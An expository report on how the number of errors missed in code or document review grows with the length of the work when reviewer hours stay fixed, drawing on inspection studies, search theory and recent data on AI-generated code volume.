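# How undetected errors grow with the length of reviewed work when reviewer hours are fixed

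## Review under a fixed number of hours: the quantities involved

Review is reading a piece of work, usually someone else's, to find errors before anyone relies on it. Programmers review code, engineers review designs and referees review proofs. The hours available for review do not automatically grow with the length of the work. Errors that reviewers miss stay in, so it matters how their number changes when the work gets longer but the hours stay fixed.

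A reviewer with four hours to check a 400-line program can read every line once at 100 lines an hour. If the program grows to 1,600 lines and the reviewer still has four hours, reading every line requires a pace of 400 lines an hour. Keeping the old pace would leave 1,200 lines unread. The reviewer could also read somewhat faster and skip fewer lines, for example by reading half the program at 200 lines an hour. However the reviewer divides the four hours, the average time per line, counting unread lines, falls from 36 seconds to nine.

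### Symbols and definitions

Let L be the length of the work in lines of code, and let B be the review budget, the total number of reviewer hours available. If the reviewers cover the whole text once between them, the review rate is r = L/B lines per reviewer hour. If four people each read everything, they share the budget, so each has to read four times as fast, at 4L/B.

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976), the IBM paper behind most later work on the subject, gives the standard definition of an error, or defect: any condition that causes a malfunction or keeps the program from reaching expected or specified results. A clumsy variable name is therefore not an error unless a specification forbids it, although reviewers often comment on such things.

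Error density, d, is the expected number of errors per line before review. An expected number is an average over many repetitions of the same situation, so it can be a fraction, and any one program may have more or fewer errors than expected. A program of L lines has dL expected errors.

The detection probability, p, is the chance that a reviewer finds an error that is there. It depends on how fast the reviewer reads, hence the notation p(r). The miss probability is the remainder, m(r) = 1 − p(r). On a line that nobody reads, m is 1. The expected number of undetected errors is then

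U = dL · m(L/B).

Suppose, for illustration, that the code has 20 errors per thousand lines, and that the reviewer finds half of them at 100 lines an hour but a quarter at 400.

| Quantity | Symbol | Short program | Long program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in lines | L | 400 | 1,600 |
| Budget in hours | B | 4 | 4 |
| Review rate | r = L/B | 100 | 400 |
| Expected errors before review | dL | 8 | 32 |
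| Detection probability (supposed) | p(r) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Miss probability | m(r) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Undetected errors | U | 4 | 24 |

The program is four times as long and has six times as many undetected errors. If the reviewer had still found half of the errors, U would have been 16, in proportion to length, so the other eight result from reading faster. Skipping lines is even worse with these numbers, because a careful reading of only 400 lines finds four errors and leaves 28. The growth exponent, E, is the percentage rise in U for a one percent rise in L. Growth is linear when E is 1 and superlinear when E is greater than 1, and which of the two occurs depends on whether m rises with r.

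A reviewer's records show only the found density, the number of errors reported per line, which equals d times p. A low figure can therefore mean clean code or hurried reading. One module in a sample listing in Fagan has 323 lines and 10 reported errors, about 31 per thousand lines. If the inspectors caught half of the errors, ten more remained and d was about 62 per thousand lines.

### Formal inspection and the pull request

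Most advice about reading speed comes from formal inspection, Fagan's method. A typical team consists of a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, its coder and a tester. Each first studies the material alone. The team then meets, and a reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the work aloud, covering every piece of logic at least once. When someone finds an error, the moderator notes its type and severity and the reading continues, because errors are repaired after the meeting. The moderator then checks the repairs, and if they changed more than five percent of the material, the team inspects everything again. The moderator's summary form has columns for lines of code and for hours spent preparing and meeting, so anyone can calculate a review rate from it.

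Researchers disagree about whether errors are found in preparation or in the meeting. In Fagan's scheme, reviewers use preparation mainly to understand the work, then look for errors in the meeting. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, cites a study by Eick and colleagues in which preparation alone could find 90 percent of the defects, and other work that found meetings had negligible value. Fagan replied that many of these studies observed inspections that didn't follow the rules. The disagreement matters for r because a study that times only the meeting may omit the reading that finds the errors.

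Today's usual form of review is much lighter. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace it to open-source projects whose contributors lived too far apart to meet, so they sent proposed changes to a mailing list for comment. GitHub, a code-hosting site that opened in 2008, popularised the pull request. A programmer proposes a change, the site displays the altered lines, and colleagues comment when it suits them. At least one colleague approves the change before it joins the main code. Automated builds and tests often run before the human review, which generally ends within hours or a day.

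A pull request has no designated reader, no meeting and no prescribed pace. The reviewer mainly sees what has changed, whereas an inspection team works through a whole module. Reviewers also use pull requests to teach newcomers and keep track of colleagues' work, and the formula for U does not include that value. Researchers have to infer r for pull requests because the site records when a comment or an approval arrives but not how long anyone spent reading. An approval without comment may follow an hour of study or none at all.

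### Recommended reading rates

Paulk lists a typical set of rules from the inspection tradition. An inspector preparing alone should cover about 100 lines of code an hour and no more than 200. The meeting should cover about 125 lines an hour and no more than 250. The best number of inspectors is four, and no meeting should last more than two hours. Fagan explains the two-hour limit by noting that most teams find fewer errors after that point and recover after doing different work for a while. Fagan's own rates from 1976 are a little higher, and for one business program at the insurer Aetna they are far higher.

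| Lines of code per hour | Usual rule in Paulk | Limit in Paulk | Fagan, systems code | Fagan, Aetna program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual preparation | 100 | 200 | 125 | 709 |
| Meeting | 125 | 250 | 150 | 539 |

By the usual rule, the reviewer with 1,600 lines needs 16 hours of preparation, or eight at the maximum reading rate. Finishing in four hours means reading at twice that maximum. A full inspection takes much more time, because every inspector reads all the code and then attends a meeting. For four inspectors at the usual rates, 400 lines take about 29 person-hours and 1,600 lines about 115. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of lecture slides on inspection experiments, gives a similar figure for actual practice, about 20 person-hours for each inspection of 300 to 350 lines, excluding repair work. At that rate, half a million lines of code require some 1,500 inspections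 and 30,000 person-hours, so it is easy to see why budgets fall short of what the rules require. Paulk found that even teams that hold reviews consistently may read faster than the rules recommend.

These rates are rules of thumb. Fagan offers the systems-programming figures as conservative starting values for projects that don't yet have their own history. The Aetna program is evidence against treating 200 lines an hour as a sharp limit. Its inspectors prepared at more than three times that pace, and the design and code inspections together still found 82 percent of the errors known after six months of use. This is only one program of 4,439 statements, the 82 percent combines two rounds of inspection, and the total excludes errors that never surfaced. Still, the result suggests that a safe pace for routine business code may be several times the safe pace for an operating system.

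### Longer work, and more of it

AI systems have raised L much faster than anyone has raised B. According to *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged as of May. The company cautions that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but more lines still mean more work for reviewers. Individual assignments are also getting longer. In March 2024 Claude could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later it could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours.

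The pattern extends beyond one company. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source projects in AI research and development. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183 percent. Among pull requests with no detectable AI use, the share that received a human review held at roughly 80 percent, but human comments per thousand lines fell by about half. The drop is consistent with faster reading, but cleaner or more repetitive code would also draw fewer comments per line. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that load per reviewer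 has already doubled inside one software firm.

Programmers describe the same problem. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed blog posts and forum threads and found that accounts usually start from the premise that reviewing capacity grows with the number of staff, while AI multiplies what each of them produces. When review hours stay fixed, the most common reaction reported is to skim. These are personal accounts, not measurements, and Agarwal and colleagues note that studies conflict on whether AI-written pull requests are larger or smaller than human ones. That conflict matters less for calculating r, because a reviewer with four hours has the same 1,600 lines to cover whether they arrive as one change or as ten changes of 160 lines.

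B counts only human hours. Tests and automated reviewers that remove errors before a person opens the file lower d rather than raise B. They can help a lot without slowing the human reviewer. Anthropic estimates that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

### Work other than code

Most measurements of review speed and missed errors come from code, because its lines are easy to count and because later testing and use expose many of the errors that reviewers missed. Those later discoveries give researchers a denominator for estimating p. A research report may never be tested in a comparable way. The formula for U is not specific to software, but applying values measured on code to reports, proofs or research assumes that the values hold there too.

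The assumption has some support. Fagan reports successful inspections of designs in English prose, and the NASA definition quoted in *A Family of Empirical Studies* extends inspection to requirements, test plans and documentation. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) argues for inspecting spreadsheets in the same way, partly because of general research on human error, and repeats the figure of about 100 lines of code an hour for best results. All of these are still closely related to software. In a mathematical proof, one false step near the beginning can invalidate everything after it, so the number of errors per line is a poorer measure of the damage.

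Recommended rates for reviewing prose differ. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) gives the best rate for inspecting documents as about one 300-word page per hour. The rules in Paulk allow about 100 lines of design text per hour, or about 1,000 words if each line has ten. In four hours, a reviewer would cover about 1,200 words at the first rate and 4,000 at the second.

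## The basic model and the condition for faster-than-proportional growth

The equation U = dL · m(L/B) makes five assumptions. Error density is the same at every length. A reviewer's chance of finding one error doesn't depend on which others have been found. Reviewers read every line at the same speed, they read it only once, and their total hours stay the same however long the work is. Real reviews depart from all five, but some departures affect the growth of U much more than others.

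### From one line to the whole work

Each line contains d errors on average, of which d · m(r) remain after review. Expected values add, so the expected number of errors remaining in L lines is dL · m(r). Substituting r = L/B gives U = dL · m(L/B).

Constant density means that a 1,600-line program has four times as many errors as a 400-line one. This assumption ignores any tendency for longer work to be more complicated, or for short files to have more errors per line. Errors can still cluster in a few passages without changing U, because d is an average.

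This equation does not require independence. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved a more general version in which every possible fault has its own chance of being present and its own chance of escaping a check. The expected number of faults left equals the expected number present times the average miss probability, with each fault weighted by its chance of being present. If spotting one error helps a reviewer spot a related one, the average already includes that help. Independence matters only for the chance that no error survives, which comes up at the end of this section.

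Writing the miss probability as m(r) also assumes that length affects it only through speed. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, give a reason to doubt this. They traced files from 330,343 pull requests to see which ones later needed a bug fix. The share was above 60 percent when the pull request contained two or three files, 35 percent when it contained ten, and above 59 percent when it contained more than twenty. They attribute the high share in very small pull requests to reviewers seeing too little context. The shares depend on both error density and detection, so they don't measure m, but they suggest that each line is not always easier to check in a shorter piece of work.

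The assumption that reviewers read at an even speed is an idealisation. Fregnan and colleagues, in *First Come First Served* (2022), ran an experiment with 106 participants and found that the odds of finding a defect were 64 percent lower when it was in the file shown last. At those odds, a reviewer who would find half of the errors in the first file would find about 26 percent of those in the last. The effect differed between the two bugs in the experiment. The pattern is much weaker in the pull requests that Rahman and colleagues studied, where the share of files that later needed a bug fix rose from 56.7 percent in first position to 61.5 percent in thirtieth. When speed varies, U depends on how reviewers divide their hours as well as on their average pace.

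The single-pass model leaves out second readings and second readers. *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999) uses the usual formula for a team: if each of k reviewers finds an error with probability p, at least one of them finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Two reviewers who each find 40 percent of errors would together find 64 percent. Littlewood and colleagues showed that such figures are too optimistic whenever some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose there are equally many easy and hard errors, and a reading misses 20 percent of the easy ones and 80 percent of the hard ones. One reading misses half of all errors. After a second reading with the same miss rates, 34 percent remain, rather than the 25 percent expected if the readings were independent, because most of the errors missed the first time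 are hard ones.

The equation treats an error as gone once a reviewer finds it, although a repair can introduce a new one. In *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, McCann uses industry averages compiled by Capers Jones to put the chance of a bad repair at about eight percent.

When reviewer hours are fixed, nobody adds time as the amount to check grows. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, instead models a worker who can add time and checks an AI-written draft for as long as checking is expected to save more time than it takes. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours later. The best policy lets an error through in about 0.85 percent of drafts, whether 2 percent or 30 percent of the drafts are faulty, because the worker checks for longer when errors are more common. The worker spends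 a hundred times as long on a hundred such drafts as on one, so missed errors grow in proportion to the work.

Pull requests look closer to the fixed-hours case. Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file lowers the odds that any given file receives a comment by about 8.7 percent. If reviewers divided a fixed amount of attention equally, going from ten files to eleven would cut each file's share by about 9 percent. The observed drop is therefore roughly what fixed hours would produce at that size, although comments are only a proxy for attention.

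### The growth exponent

To find how fast U grows, take logarithms of both sides:

ln U = ln d + ln L + ln m(L/B).

The growth exponent E is the slope of ln U against ln L. With d and B constant, one percent more lines means one percent more errors to find and a reading pace one percent higher. The faster pace raises the miss probability by ε percent. Therefore

E = 1 + ε, where ε = r · m′(r)/m(r).

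Here m′(r) is the slope of the miss probability at pace r, and multiplying it by r/m(r) expresses it in percentage terms. In the earlier example, where a program four times as long had six times as many undetected errors, ε averages 0.29 and E averages 1.29.

Since r and m(r) are positive, ε is positive exactly when m′(r) is. Undetected errors therefore grow superlinearly at speeds where reviewers miss more by reading faster, and linearly at speeds where m is flat. m can be flat when a reviewer reads so slowly that they would find nothing more with extra time, or so fast that they miss nearly every error.

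The miss elasticity measures proportional change in m, so the same percentage-point drop in p matters more when reviewers start out catching most errors. A drop from 95 to 90 percent doubles the number of missed errors per line, while a drop from 25 to 20 percent raises it by only 7 percent.

McCann published a cost model that is in effect a special case of the equation. It sets the miss probability at 0.00075 times the number of lines read per hour and assumes 40 errors per thousand lines, counting only those that inspection or testing eventually finds. Because the miss probability is proportional to reading speed, ε = 1 and E = 2, so a program twice as long has four times as many missed errors. With four hours of preparation, reviewers would miss 1.2 errors in 400 lines and 19.2 in 1,600. These numbers come from simulated data that imitate a confidential Lockheed Martin project. The proportional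 rule cannot hold above about 1,330 lines an hour, where the miss probability reaches one.

### When density and hours change with length

Density and hours can both vary with length. It is convenient to make each proportional to a power of length, L^b for density and L^s for hours. As before, the exponents can be read as percentages, so one percent more length brings b percent more errors per line and s percent more reviewer hours. Laitenberger and colleagues used the same kind of curve to relate size, preparation effort and detected defects in more than 300 reviews at the telecoms firm Lucent.

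If hours grow as L^s, the pace L/B grows as L^(1 − s). Total errors before review grow as L^(1 + b). Repeating the calculation with logarithms gives

E = 1 + b + (1 − s)ε.

The 1 reflects that more lines hold more errors even if nothing else changes. The b adds the change in errors per line, and (1 − s)ε adds the effect of reading faster, which any extra reviewer hours reduce. Growth is superlinear when b + (1 − s)ε is above zero, linear when it equals zero and sublinear when it is below zero. Every row of the table except the first uses an illustrative miss elasticity of 0.3.

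| Situation | b | s | ε | E | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hours, speed has no effect on detection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Linear |
| Fixed hours, faster reading misses more | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.30 | Superlinear |
| Hours grow with the square root of length | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.15 | Superlinear |
| Hours grow in proportion to length | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.00 | Linear |
| Hours grow faster than length | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.85 | Sublinear |
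| Longer work is denser in errors, hours in proportion | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.20 | Superlinear |
| Longer work has fewer errors per line, fixed hours | −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.80 | Sublinear |

When s = 1, the miss elasticity drops out because reviewers read at the same pace as before. Reviewing capacity often grows more slowly than the work. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. If each reviewer's hours stayed the same, s was about 0.36, with work counted in pull requests.

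A negative b can completely cancel the effect of hurried reading. The value of −0.5 in the last row is based on McCann's plots of revisions per line against file size for two Java projects, which had slopes of −0.51 and −0.61. Revisions are a stand-in for errors, and a pattern across files within a project may not hold across whole projects. A program can grow tenfold by adding files of the usual size, which need not change its average error density.

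### Why superlinear growth has a limit

A miss probability cannot exceed one, so with constant density U can never exceed dL, the number of errors present at the start. There is a lower limit as well. A reviewer with unlimited time finds a share c of the errors, the detection ceiling, and misses the remaining 1 − c. If faster reading never improves detection, m(r) is at least 1 − c at every speed, and

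(1 − c) · dL ≤ U ≤ dL.

Both limits are straight lines through the origin when plotted against length. A short work with plenty of reviewer hours lies near the lower line. As the work gets longer and reviewers have to read faster, U grows more than proportionally with length, rising from the lower line toward the upper one. It approaches the upper line provided that a reviewer who reads fast enough finds almost nothing.

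Suppose that code has 20 errors per thousand lines and that careful review misses 40 percent of them. Careful review then leaves 8 errors per thousand lines and no review leaves 20, so missed errors per line can rise at most 2.5-fold, however long the code becomes. The general limit is 1/(1 − c), where c is the fraction of errors that careful review catches, so the limit is higher for better reviewers. If careful review misses only 5 percent, hurrying can multiply the missed errors per line by up to 20.

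By the same argument, a high growth exponent can last only over a limited range of lengths. Starting from a miss probability of 40 percent, E can average at most 1.40 over a tenfold increase in length, 1.20 over a hundredfold increase and 1.13 over a thousandfold one. An exponent measured on programs of a few hundred lines is thus a poor guide to programs of a few hundred thousand, where growth may be close to linear again, along the upper line, because almost every error goes undetected.

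Changes in the budget don't affect the upper limit, since even a reviewer with no hours leaves only the dL errors that were already there. But a positive b removes the limit on missed errors per line. With b = 0.2, density doubles each time the work becomes 32 times as long. In the example with a 40 percent miss probability, missed errors per line could then be up to 5 times their original level after one such increase and 10 times after two. Even if hours grew in proportion to length, missed errors per line would double each time. A line of code can hold only so many errors, so b can't stay positive forever, but it could over any range of lengths that matters in practice.

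### Total errors, errors per line and the chance of a clean result

People who say that longer work is less safe may mean that reviewers miss more errors in total, that they miss more per line, or that at least one serious error is more likely to go undetected. The total number of missed errors rises whenever E is above zero, as it is in every row of the table above. The number per line rises only when E is above 1. The chance that at least one serious error goes undetected can rise steeply even when the number per line stays the same.

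If the number of missed errors follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − e^(−U). The Poisson distribution describes counts of events that have many independent opportunities to occur, each unlikely. For serious errors alone, the formula uses the expected number of missed serious errors in place of U. The next table continues the example with 20 errors per thousand lines, on the assumption that one missed error in 20 is serious.

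| | 400 lines, 4 hours | 1,600 lines, 16 hours | 1,600 lines, 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| Missed errors per thousand lines | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that a serious error survives | 18% | 55% | 70% |

Most of the increase in risk comes from length alone. Even when reviewers have 16 hours and work as carefully as before, the chance that a serious error survives triples. Hurrying adds another 15 percentage points. For much longer programs, the expected number of missed serious errors is more informative than the chance that at least one survives. That chance is already above 99 percent when reviewers can expect to miss five, and it barely changes when they can expect to miss ten.

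Studies of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, use the same arithmetic. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers agents with a constant risk of failure per unit of task length. Their success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, and the tasks they complete 80 percent of the time are about a third as long as those they complete half the time. Likewise, for review with E = 1, work with an 80 percent chance of containing no serious error is about a third as long as work with a 50 percent chance.

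This calculation does assume independence. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that in AI models' written reasoning, 8.9 percent of steps contain an error when the previous step did, against 3.1 percent when the previous step was correct. Such bunching does not change the expected number of errors but concentrates them in fewer works, so more works have none. If the 1.2 serious errors expected in the hurried review always came in groups of four, the chance that any survived would be 26 percent instead of 70 percent. Reviewers who overlook a whole misunderstood passage also cause bunching.

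Predictions that assume independent errors can be far off in practice. Under that assumption, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has less than an even chance of a flawless run at 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats that figure only as a baseline, because agents recover from some errors and because errors depend on one another. On chains of 20 subtasks, *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) measured a 74.4 percent success rate, where independence predicted 41.4 percent. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which relies mainly on a chain's last subtask and skips many of the earlier checks. Even so, 1 − e^(−U) is best read as a rough estimate that is probably too high when errors cluster.

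Serious errors need their own miss probability as well. The table assumes that reviewers miss serious errors as often as trivial ones, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method can be very good at finding small faults and poor at finding the ones that cause most failures. They showed that a program's chance of failing in use is proportional to the average miss probability of its faults, weighted by how often each fault causes a failure. If hurried reviewers still catch the worst errors, this weighted average rises more slowly with speed than m does, and the risk of failure grows more slowly than U.

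## How detection falls with review speed, and the growth each curve produces

Undetected errors grow superlinearly when faster reading makes reviewers miss more, and the shape of the miss probability m(r) determines how steeply. Researchers studied the effect in factories before they studied it in software. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) describes seven studies in which speed affected accuracy in much the same way across products. The theoretical models it considers only partly explain these results.

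The simplest candidate curve for code is a straight line fitted to software inspections. The theory of searching for ships and submarines gives an exponential curve, and studies of factory inspectors add an upper limit to it. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use 40 errors per thousand lines (d = 0.04) and a budget of four hours (B = 4).

### Linear loss

McCann's 2004 cost model, in which the miss probability is proportional to reading speed, gives

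p(r) = 1 − 0.00075r.

Every extra 100 lines an hour therefore costs 7.5 percentage points of detection. Inspectors find 92.5 percent of errors at 100 lines an hour, 77.5 percent at 300 and 40 percent at 800. The miss probability is 0.00075r, and substituting r = L/B gives

U = 0.00075 · dL²/B.

Missed errors grow with the square of length, so E is 2 until the miss probability reaches one.

The four-hour budget covers only preparation. In McCann's example, preparation and meetings together take four times as much labour as preparation alone, so the full inspection takes about 16 hours. A team with four hours for everything would have one hour to prepare, so it would read 400 lines at 400 lines an hour and miss 4.8 errors instead of 1.2.

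The slope of the line has a standard error of 0.0000387, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.00066 to 0.00084. McCann's test of the slope has seven degrees of freedom, which means the line was fitted to only eight or nine data points, and the published data are simulated. The line is therefore a plausible summary of one company's experience at ordinary inspection speeds, but McCann recommends a curve near either end of the range.

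At the slow end, the line implies that an inspector who works slowly enough finds every error, partly because McCann's figures leave out errors that nobody ever discovers. If one error in ten is of a kind that neither inspectors nor testers ever notice, the true miss probability at 100 lines an hour is 16.8 percent, not 7.5 percent. E at that speed then falls from 2 to 1.40, because much of what inspectors miss no longer depends on their speed. If instead no error is permanently hidden and testers catch half of what inspectors miss, the correction is smaller and E is about 1.93.

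The fitted line has a different problem at high speeds. It gives the number of errors found as dL(1 − 0.00075L/B), which peaks at 53 when the program has 2,667 lines. Beyond that length, inspectors find fewer errors as the program grows, and they find none in a program of 5,333 lines, though they would find 53 if they spent the same hours on only half of it. The line was fitted at moderate speeds, so it isn't evidence that very fast reading is this ineffective, though it may be.

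### Random search

The exponential curve comes from the mathematician B. O. Koopman. Hohzaki's review of search games dates the academic study of search to Koopman's 1946 book on the US Navy's anti-submarine operations. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives Koopman's formula from three assumptions. The first is that the missing object is stationary and equally likely to be anywhere in the search area. The second is that the searcher always sees it within a certain distance and never beyond. The third is that stretches of the searcher's path are placed independently of one another, so some places get covered twice and others not at all.

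Let A be the size of the search area and Z the total area that the searcher sweeps, counting overlaps each time. Divide the path into n equal pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of Z/n, so it has a chance of Z/(nA) of passing over the object. The chance that every piece misses is

(1 − Z/(nA))ⁿ,

which approaches e^(−Z/A) as n grows. The searcher therefore finds the object with probability 1 − e^(−Z/A). The ratio Z/A is the coverage. At a coverage of one, the searcher has swept an area as large as the whole region but has a 63 percent chance of success, because part of the effort went over ground already searched.

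To apply this to review, suppose that a reviewer can properly examine k lines in an hour. In B hours the reviewer examines kB lines' worth of text, counting repeats, out of L. Coverage is kB/L, or k/r, and

p(r) = 1 − e^(−k/r).

The characteristic rate k is the pace at which a perfectly organised reviewer would examine every line exactly once. A reviewer who examines lines at random finds 63 percent of errors at rate k, 86 percent at k/2 and 39 percent at 2k.

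The same formula can be derived without assuming that the searcher moves at random. Forrest (1975), in *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, starts from a detection rate, the chance per unit of time that a searcher who has not yet found the target will find it. If that rate is constant, the chance of still having missed the target falls exponentially with time. A reviewer who has not yet found the error in a faulty line is then as likely to find it in the next second as in the one before. With k = 300, the reviewer needs 12 seconds per line to reach a coverage of one.

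The growth exponent follows from the logarithm of the miss probability, which is −k/r. Raising r by one percent shrinks k/r by about one percent, so m rises by about k/r percent. The miss elasticity is therefore k/r, and

E = 1 + k/r.

Undetected errors grow fastest proportionally when reviewers read slowly. With k = 300, E is 4 at 100 lines an hour, 2.5 at 200 and 1.38 at 800. E is higher at slow speeds because a slow reviewer misses few errors to begin with. In four hours, the reviewer misses 0.8 errors in a 400-line program and 7.1 in an 800-line one, about nine times as many for twice the length.

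For very long programs, E approaches one and the number of errors found levels off at dkB. In this example the limit is 48, the average number of errors in the 1,200 lines' worth of text that a reviewer can examine in four hours.

An organised searcher wastes less effort. The U.S. Coast Guard treats random search as the lower limit for organised searches and perfect parallel sweeps, which never overlap or leave gaps, as the upper limit. A 79 percent chance of detection requires a coverage of 0.79 with perfect sweeps and 1.56 with random search. For a 1,200-line program and k = 300, perfect sweeps would take about 3.2 hours and random search about 6.2.

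A perfectly systematic reviewer would find every error in the first 1,200 lines of a program and miss every error after that. U would be zero at 800 lines, 16 at 1,600 and 80 at 3,200. Real searchers fall between these limits. In *Human performance in sampling inspection* (1979), 60 students who set their own pace decided when to stop in a way that closely matched systematic search. Later work on the best inspection speed covers random search, in *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992), and systematic search, in a companion paper.

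A search can also be less efficient than random search. Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, points out that a searcher who moves continuously cannot satisfy Koopman's independence assumption, since the next place searched is always beside the last. He models a searcher who drifts back and forth along a line. The chance of success at first grows with the square root of time, because the searcher keeps returning to places already searched. If a reviewer drifted through a long file this way, doubling the hours would raise the number of errors found by only about 41 percent.

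### A ceiling on detection

Inspectors often look straight at a fault and pass it, but the random search model treats every error they look at as recognised. The industrial engineer C. G. Drury allowed for these misses by separating inspection into search, finding a suspicious spot, and decision, judging whether it is a fault. *Inspection of Sheet Materials* (1975) tested the two parts separately on flat glass. In one experiment inspectors had to locate known defects in sheets. In the other they looked directly at a small dot and judged whether it met the required standard. The results supplied the parameters for predicting how inspectors would perform in the factory.

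More time helps search because the inspector can look in more places. It does much less for a decision when the inspector lacks the information to make it correctly. Errors that a reviewer cannot recognise keep detection below the ceiling c, so the detection probability becomes

p(r) = c(1 − e^(−k/r)).

Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Two-component model of security inspection*, tested this kind of curve on 416 airport X-ray screeners. Each screener judged 40 images of passenger bags, half of which contained a bomb. They recorded the time of every response and fitted a curve to each screener's correct detections over time, with one parameter for search time and another for time not spent searching. On average, the fit explained 82 percent of the variation for correct detections and 80 percent for false alarms. For 39 percent of screeners, it explained more than 90 percent of the variation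 for correct detections.

Training reduced the time spent both on search and on the rest of the task. Screeners who had completed an average of 88 sessions with a training program took 5.7 seconds to identify a bomb correctly, compared with 9.1 seconds for those who had not. In the formula, training can raise k as well as c.

This is good evidence that the two-part curve describes visual inspection, but weaker evidence about hurried review. The screeners chose how long to look, so the curves show when they responded, and an experiment that halved their time could give a different result. Any cumulative count of responses also starts at zero, climbs and flattens, so a fairly good fit is easy to get. For security reasons, Ghylin and colleagues multiplied the published detection figures by an undisclosed constant, so readers can't get a value of c from them.

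The growth exponent for this curve is

E = 1 + c(k/r)e^(−k/r) / (1 − c + c·e^(−k/r)).

The numerator is the rise in the miss probability, in percentage points, caused by reading one percent faster, and the denominator is the miss probability. The next table compares all three curves. The values k = 300 and c = 0.7 were chosen to show the shape of the curves and do not come from any study.

| Four hours of review, 40 errors per thousand lines | 400 lines | 800 lines | 1,600 lines | 3,200 lines |
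|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review rate, lines per hour | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Errors before review | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Missed, linear loss | 1.2 | 4.8 | 19.2 | 76.8 |
| Missed, random search | 0.8 | 7.1 | 30.2 | 88.0 |
| Missed, random search with ceiling | 5.4 | 14.6 | 40.4 | 100.0 |
| E, linear loss | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| E, random search | 4.00 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.38 |
| E, random search with ceiling | 1.31 | 1.51 | 1.39 | 1.23 |

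For the longest program, the three estimates of missed errors are within about 30 percent of one another. For the shortest, they differ almost sevenfold, mostly because of the ceiling. The reviewer with a ceiling misses 5.4 errors in 400 lines, of which 4.8 are errors they would never recognise and only about 0.6 are missed for lack of time. Doubling the review time from four hours to eight would reduce the total from 5.4 to 4.8. In the 3,200-line program, lack of time accounts for about 62 of the 100 missed errors, and the same doubling would catch 19 more.

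A team that reviews short changes carefully may therefore see almost no benefit from extra hours and conclude that review speed hardly matters. But it could catch a much smaller share of errors when the changes become longer. To improve its review of short changes, the team would need to raise c, for instance by choosing reviewers who know the system better or giving them the specification.

A ceiling stops E from rising without limit as reviewers slow down. E starts near one for very short programs, where the unrecognisable errors dominate, rises to a peak as programs get longer, then falls back toward one as the reviewer begins to miss nearly everything. The height of the peak depends only on c, while its position depends on both c and k.

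| Ceiling c | Highest E | Review rate at the peak, if k = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.28 | 235 |
| 0.70 | 1.51 | 198 |
| 0.90 | 2.10 | 143 |
| 0.95 | 2.52 | 119 |

McCann's exponent of 2 is compatible with random search only if careful reviewers can recognise close to 90 percent of errors, or more. If they can recognise only a smaller share, the exponent is lower, but they miss more errors at every length.

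The ceiling may not be a hard limit. Suppose that 70 percent of errors have a characteristic rate of 300 lines an hour, and the other 30 percent are much harder to find, with a characteristic rate of 10. Between 100 and 400 lines an hour, detection would stay within three percentage points of the curve with c = 0.7, so a researcher could hardly tell the two curves apart. At 10 lines an hour, the reviewer would find 89 percent of errors instead of 70. Few people review code that slowly, but the possibility matters for short work critical enough to justify days of study.

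### Predictions at high speed

Different formulas can fit the same observations at ordinary review speeds but predict different detection rates at higher speeds. If detection follows the curve with k = 300 and c = 0.7, a straight line through its values at 100 and 300 lines an hour stays within about one percentage point of the curve between those speeds. Above 300 lines an hour, the line keeps falling at the same rate and reaches zero at about 700, where the reviewer still finds 24 percent of errors.

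On the straight line, each additional line per hour lowers detection by the same amount, so going from 100 to 200 lines an hour lowers it as much as going from 700 to 800. On the exponential curve, the loss shrinks as speed rises, because the time spent on each line changes less. Going from 100 to 200 lines an hour cuts that time from 36 seconds to 18, while going from 700 to 800 cuts it only from 5.1 seconds to 4.5.

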